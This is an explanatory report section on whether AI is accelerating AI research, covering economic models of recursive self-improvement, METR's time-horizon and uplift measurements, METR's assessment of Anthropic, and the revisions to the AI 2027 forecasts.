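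One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that defining a good measure is most of the work, because a model can score well on a poor measure without becoming more capable. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures already exist. Besides loss on unseen text, developers could test how fast a model masters a new video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argued that a better learning method improves many abilities at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation and later used it to generate text and images.

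Patel's examples show that progress can be general even when the test is narrow, but they are less convincing about its speed. Loss on unseen text can't be used to predict which abilities a model will gain, and the relativity test would require training a new model for every attempt. Automatic checks like these remove the need for human judges, but they still require chips and time.

Data raises a similar dispute. A study that Patel funded compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The main improvements were in filtering text and generating synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. Patel infers that automated researchers could do this work too. That is a good answer for pretraining, but companies also spend heavily on data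 and practice tasks for later training, and the study doesn't show whether AI can produce those without outside experts.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the limits into a single test of "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even though human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. This requires:

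returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

The paper sets the returns at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and puts the effect of better algorithms at 6.5. The middle number must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

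The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which the paper calls very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain works out to only 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

This result is sensitive to the first input. If algorithms were improving tenfold a year, as one estimate in the paper suggests, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, below the 9% figure. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The calculation also describes a period when people still did much of the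 research, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

The science-fiction writer and futurist Ramez Naam uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) but finds a much larger gap. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On that estimate, with the paper's other inputs unchanged, the 16-point rise would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, not four times.

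Naam's argument could hold even if AI is good at research. In Smith's summary, Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up, and that faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam adds that companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. AI could then do a growing share of the work without progress accelerating, because its help would only compensate for harder problems.

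*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit from a tree. The first results can look impressive, but they don't show that the robots will ever reach the higher branches. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it had become more expensive.

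Patel agrees that today's AIs are worse than people at almost everything in the economy and lack basic learning abilities. But he argues that AI research is one of the few areas where they could soon excel, and that AI researchers could then make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. If he is right about their ability, Naam's evidence that AI can do only short pieces of research will soon be out of date. Even then, it would remain unclear how quickly the remaining problems get harder and how many experiments they require, which are the more serious parts of Naam's case.

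Two of the paper's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), find no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Does the wider economy have to grow too?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software can improve by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he put the chance of such an improvement within three years at 10–20%. If progress needs more chips and more data, AI research can't get far ahead of the wider economy, because companies have to build data centres and power supplies, and AI gains experience of real work only as businesses use it. There is no clear historical counterexample, because algorithms have improved while compute was growing rapidly.

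*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that AI's need for so much data is one of the limitations automated researchers would quickly remove. People learn from far less data, so a more efficient method is possible. But this doesn't show that AI could find one without many large experiments.

Erdil's objection is also weaker against an explosion that includes the economy. Better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips, and wider use produces more data. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if software alone is not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a simplified version in which the strengths of the loops are added together. A software loop with a strength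 of 0.7 would fade on its own, but another 0.4 from economic loops would bring the total to 1.1, above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automated software research and just 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The date depends on how the model is calibrated. The economic feedback loop is still weak in some respects. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, so they can expand well before the whole economy does.

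A limit that would stop a software intelligence explosion may therefore only delay a broader one:

| Limit | If the stock of chips is fixed | If chips and the use of AI can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Stops the explosion if labour and compute are complements, perhaps after a large burst | Slows it towards the pace of chip production |
| Tasks that need people | Stops it if people's share of essential work stops shrinking | Stops it on the same condition |
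| Work in sequence and coordination | Slows it, or stops it if parallelization technology improves too little | Slows or stops it on the same condition |
| Real-world data | Stops it if filtered and synthetic data are not enough | Slows it to the pace at which AI gains experience |

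## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

How soon these limits matter depends partly on how much research AI can already do. Researchers have tested AI on tasks of known length, timed programmers with and without its help, counted the code it writes, and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's private data. Their results range from a slowdown of about a fifth in 2025 to a rough doubling of the pace of progress in 2026, though the studies measured quite different things. Several estimate uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes its users.

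### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon measures what AI can do on its own, so it is only indirect evidence about uplift. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it in March 2025, using two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. The calculation has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, and METR records how long they take.
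2. An AI attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises, with time on a logarithmic scale.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If a model has a horizon of two hours and each doubling of task length cuts its odds of success by 45%, it will complete about 86% of 15-minute tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80% success rate can rely on it only for tasks of up to about 24 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the AI may finish them much sooner.

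| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best public model | About 1 hour |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. After it added longer tasks in early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Growth had not slowed by November 20, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year. An increase from one hour to 27 in twenty months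 implies a slightly slower doubling, every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Another LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR has therefore had few very long tasks, and has guessed the human time for many of them. Its time-horizon estimate also becomes very uncertain when a model solves nearly every task in the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

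The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person usually differs from another. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

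Multiplying the horizon by the same amount doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this range by March 2025, so it can't explain the growth in horizons since then.

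A larger uncertainty is whether the trend extends to work that no program can grade. METR's November report included some such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

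### From a slowdown to a speed-up

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked through 246 real tasks on software they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average, as Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls.

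The trial is no longer a good measure of AI's usefulness, because the tools have improved enormously and some of the developers had little experience with them. It is still a good reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity, since the developers were wrong about whether AI helped.

By 2026 many developers were so reluctant to work without AI that METR could not run the same kind of trial, according to Kwa. Surveys are a weaker substitute. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, partly because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very valuable. The same respondents estimated that their uplift in March 2025 had been 1.3 times. METR's trial had found a slowdown at about that time,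 though with different people.

Similar caution applies to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Together, the later measurements suggest that AI has gone from hindering some skilled programmers to helping most of them, but none of these measurements is as rigorous as the original trial.

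### What the companies report

AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each added about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. This task favours AI because a computer can check the result by running the code.

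*Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to rise more slowly than either. People still chose the research priorities.

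OpenAI published more detailed results in November. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. Some researchers used $23,000 worth of agents in a day.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show AI to be far less capable than METR's trend suggests. Converting benchmark scores into METR's units gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work, so OpenAI's estimate must be about 12 minutes.

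Part of that gap probably comes from the conversion, because METR's figure of 27 hours in November was for 50% success, and horizons at 80% are much shorter. The 80% standard is also harsh if some of the tasks researchers give agents are impossible. If a fifth of them were, an AI that did all the others perfectly would only just reach 80%. But the comparison supports Naam's main point that real work is messier than METR's tasks and AI is less reliable at it.

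### Why more code need not mean faster progress

AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up research. If people used to write 1,000 lines a week and AI now writes 800 of the 1,000, the AI share is 80% but the amount of code hasn't changed. People may have more time for other work, or they may spend the time they saved on writing code checking the AI's work.

Anthropic's eightfold increase is better evidence, because it measures how much code each person adds. Using the standard formula, Kwa estimated that it implies an uplift of √8, or about 2.8, for research as a whole, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and AI helps with nothing else. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other.

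But AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. People also ask AI for things they would not have bothered to write themselves, such as a web page for following a long experiment. After allowing for these problems, Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5, though he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

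Researchers' productivity is only one input to progress. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Software research also accounts for only part of the growth in effective compute, and larger training runs supply the rest. The table shows how these steps change the eightfold increase, assuming that software used to supply half of the growth in effective compute.

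| | Counting all code equally | If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Productivity of each researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Pace of software research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Pace of overall AI progress | 1.4 times | 1.25 times |

Eight times as much code could therefore speed up progress by only 25–40%, and by less after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The speedup would be larger if AI also helped researchers read, plan and interpret results.

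### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

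METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

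The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range reflects different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

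METR's figure was lower when it included all developers, and METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent increase look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone could be the better guide.

Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in pace. The public models alone were consistent with a single jump, Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models don't fit that explanation, and that newer data raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

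METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the 80% figure, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

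So far, AI seems mainly to have helped people do research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

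Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any private information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they should. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

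Anthropic had been more cautious in public in August, when it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its private central estimate was just under 2, according to Brinsa, and one of its leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

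The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

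Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she worked backwards from METR's result to how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers:

1. AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress. This assumes that METR's central estimate is right and that AI caused most of the acceleration.
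2. Training compute is not growing any faster, so software progress must have more than doubled. If software used to supply half the growth in effective compute, it must now improve three times as fast. If it supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
3. Software progress depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, with an elasticity of 1, and experimental compute has not grown unusually fast. The increase in labour must then be the square of the increase in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
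4. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, Cotra guesses, the necessary uplift is about 10.

An uplift of 10 is equivalent to each researcher fitting ten days of work into one. Having ten times as many employees would help less, because they would get in each other's way.

The third step has a large effect on the answer. The table shows the uplift needed before allowing for harder ideas, with different weights for labour:

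| Increase in software progress | Labour's weight 0.33 | Labour's weight 0.5 (Cotra) | Labour's weight 0.55 (Greenblatt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 times | 16 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 times | 27 | 9 | 7.4 |

The result depends just as much on the starting figure. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, METR's estimate for all developers, Cotra's second and third steps would give an uplift of about 2.6 to 3.2. That is close to what Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code in July.

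Cotra notes that her estimate agrees with informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, who reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the 2025 trial is a good reason to do the same. The tenfold figure is best read as an inference from METR's central estimate under Cotra's assumptions, not as a measurement.

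If AI labour did cause the doubling, though, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute holds research back, because with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could have made software progress 2.5 times as fast. He thinks a shortage could still appear later. He also suggests that some of the acceleration came from progress getting easier for a while, as with reinforcement learning. If so, the acceleration required less help from AI than Cotra calculated. After reading METR's report, he thought full automation was much closer, but was only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

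### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If compute for experiments becomes the main constraint, AI could still help by wasting less of it. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. In Cotra's formula, getting twice as much out of the same compute by choosing better experiments would speed up software research by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

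AI has also completed a whole research project. Chan and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which an automated system generated its own research ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. Reviewers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper. But METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed, which suggests that AI is much weaker at deciding what is worth measuring.

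### Does the same hold at other companies?

METR's estimate for Anthropic alone fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers, so Anthropic's rate may not apply to the whole industry. According to Chan and colleagues, Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though the extent varies by task. This wide use doesn't show how much faster Google's staff make progress.

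Naam's comparison suggests that Google's AI is no more reliable on long tasks than OpenAI's. The benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours is 177 times Google's estimate for its own work at 80% success, so that estimate must be about nine minutes. One objection, which Naam discusses, is that Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. But Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for Claude.

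## How do AI 2027 and its successors arrive at their dates?

The best-known dated forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. They come from the AI Futures Project, a small group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, along with the models behind its dates. The group later pushed its forecast dates back by several years, then moved them earlier again. By November 2026 its forecasters thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

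According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when he and his co-authors wrote the story, and some of the others had medians in the early 2030s. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year.

### Four milestones

The model follows OpenBrain's AI through four stages:

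- **Superhuman coder:** AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI that does the same for all AI research, including choosing and interpreting experiments. The group's later models drop the 30-fold requirements and ask only whether the company would rather lose its human researchers than its automated ones.
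- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** AI that surpasses the best human researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the company's median researcher.
- **Superintelligence:** AI with a similar lead over the best human professionals at every intellectual task.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed stock of chips, and how many times faster AI would make software research at each milestone.

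| Milestone | Date in the story | Median date in the model | Work to next milestone at human pace | Speed of software research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times |
| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
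| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

The 80% interval for the 95-year gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the one for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

### Dating the superhuman coder

The first date comes from a separate model, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which uses two methods. The simpler one extends METR's trend in time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, then chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks, and Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.

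AI 2027 gave about equal weight to two curves for the length of tasks that AI can complete, one in which the doubling time stays the same and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It then added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough to run in large numbers, and shortened the total because AI would help with the research along the way.

The other method starts from the date when AI reaches top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours. The forecasters then estimated how long AI would take to get from those scores to real research work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own estimates, argued in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that this gap could be large. The benchmark tasks involve writing about 500 lines of code in a controlled environment, whereas a superhuman coder has to handle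 every coding task in AI research at 30 times the speed of a leading company's best engineer.

### From four years to four months

The gap between superhuman coder and SAR shows how the takeoff model works. Suppose people would need four years to cross it. AI makes research 5 times faster at the start and 25 times faster at the end. If the speed-up rises by the same proportion with each year's worth of progress, the four years shrink like this:

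| Work at human pace | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 to 7.5 times | 2.0 months |
| Second year | 7.5 to 11 times | 1.3 months |
| Third year | 11 to 17 times | 0.9 months |
| Fourth year | 17 to 25 times | 0.6 months |

The total is 4.8 months. The forecast's median is about four months because Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR.

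The fivefold speed-up is a guess based on a list of ways in which cheap, fast programming could save compute, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts or giving all the chips to the most promising project for a while. Multiplying the guesses for the individual items gave 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5.

For SAR, a similar list gave a speed-up of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They preferred to build an estimate in steps. Researchers who worked 30 times as fast would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so they might make progress only 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers might multiply that by 3, and making them all as good as the best might multiply it by 2.5. A lack of diversity among the copies might halve the result, to about 26. The 2.5 came from asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and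 Google DeepMind. A different survey, with five respondents, led to 24, and the forecast uses 25.

The 19-year estimate for the next gap is even more sensitive to guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would need about ten years of work to produce AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to reach SAR, which multiplies the total by 1.5. They define the next gap as twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19. If the earlier step took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19.

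### A curve that always reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the timeline model's code. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) objects most strongly to the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. The doubling times form a series like the one in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, and it has a finite sum:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

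After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, so it meets any requirement. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a required horizon, without accounting for AI's help and counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
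| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, making the starting AI 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. A Reddit user ran the group's full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Data still affected the forecasts. The date of infinity depends on the first doubling time, which the forecasters based on recent progress, and a first doubling of nine months would have moved it from 45 months to 90. The median also moved by years in the nanosecond test, because many runs used the constant doubling time. But in the accelerating runs, the present level of AI hardly mattered. The 10% figure that made them accelerate was not based on any measurement, and the original model gave it no range of uncertainty.

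One of the forecasters' arguments for acceleration was that, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one day to two. titotal doubted that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples, and examples of short tasks are much more common. Another argument was that AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually steepen sharply. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has started or how strong it is.

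They also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this counts against their case, because shorter delays make progress look faster than it is. Lifland, who had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, agreed to remove the argument. He disagreed with titotal about method, but he revised the model and used a range of values for the rate of acceleration. His revisions noticeably lengthened his timelines but still left a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but thought that in places it demanded too close a match with past data.

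### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced both models in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a single simulation that covers the whole period in three stages.

**Automating coding.** This stage ends with an Automated Coder, AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecasters still extend METR's trend and guess what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, but they now make the horizon depend on effective compute instead of the date. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if the supply of chips or researchers does, and faster if AI speeds up research.

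**Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, and long if a shortage of compute for experiments limits what the extra code can achieve.

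During the **intelligence explosion**, people no longer contribute, and the outcome depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, it doesn't. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the *AI 2027* model each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling took four months, the fifth would take about eight months in the new model and one month in the old. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the new simulations. The new model also includes growth in compute, so progress can continue even where taste alone would not sustain it.

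With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon model had given January 2027 with the accelerating curve and September 2028 with the constant doubling time, so the delay was between three and five years. The group traced the five-year difference to four changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
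| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | about 1 year |

The two-year delay came partly from correcting mistakes. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that overstated AI's effect between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. Correcting these mistakes and other assumptions moved the group's forecasts more than new evidence about AI did.

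The forecasters then adjusted the model's dates by judgement. Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data. Kokotajlo moved his a year later, to 2030, though he noticed that this clashed with his intuition that coding would be fully automated in less than five years.

### April and August 2026

The dates soon began moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence was METR's updated set of tasks and its results for new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

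Part of the change came from Kokotajlo being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to lower his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways of dating the Automated Coder, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, extends coding uplift. It assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially, and it needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's were:

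- a current uplift of 2
- a doubling time of 5 months for the part above 1
- an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder

The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. That date depends heavily on the present uplift. It would be about September 2027 if the uplift were 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, and around spring 2030 if the uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound.

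In the full model, AI's growing help with research makes uplift rise faster. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, gave a median of January 2029. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, but Lifland was 90% confident only that it would arrive by October 2070.

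Kokotajlo gained some confidence because time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three and fed them into the same model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The August model also added the time it takes to train a new model with better algorithms, a delay that Ord calls generation time. Earlier versions had wrongly let those algorithms improve AI immediately. The correction made very fast takeoffs less likely.

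### The November update

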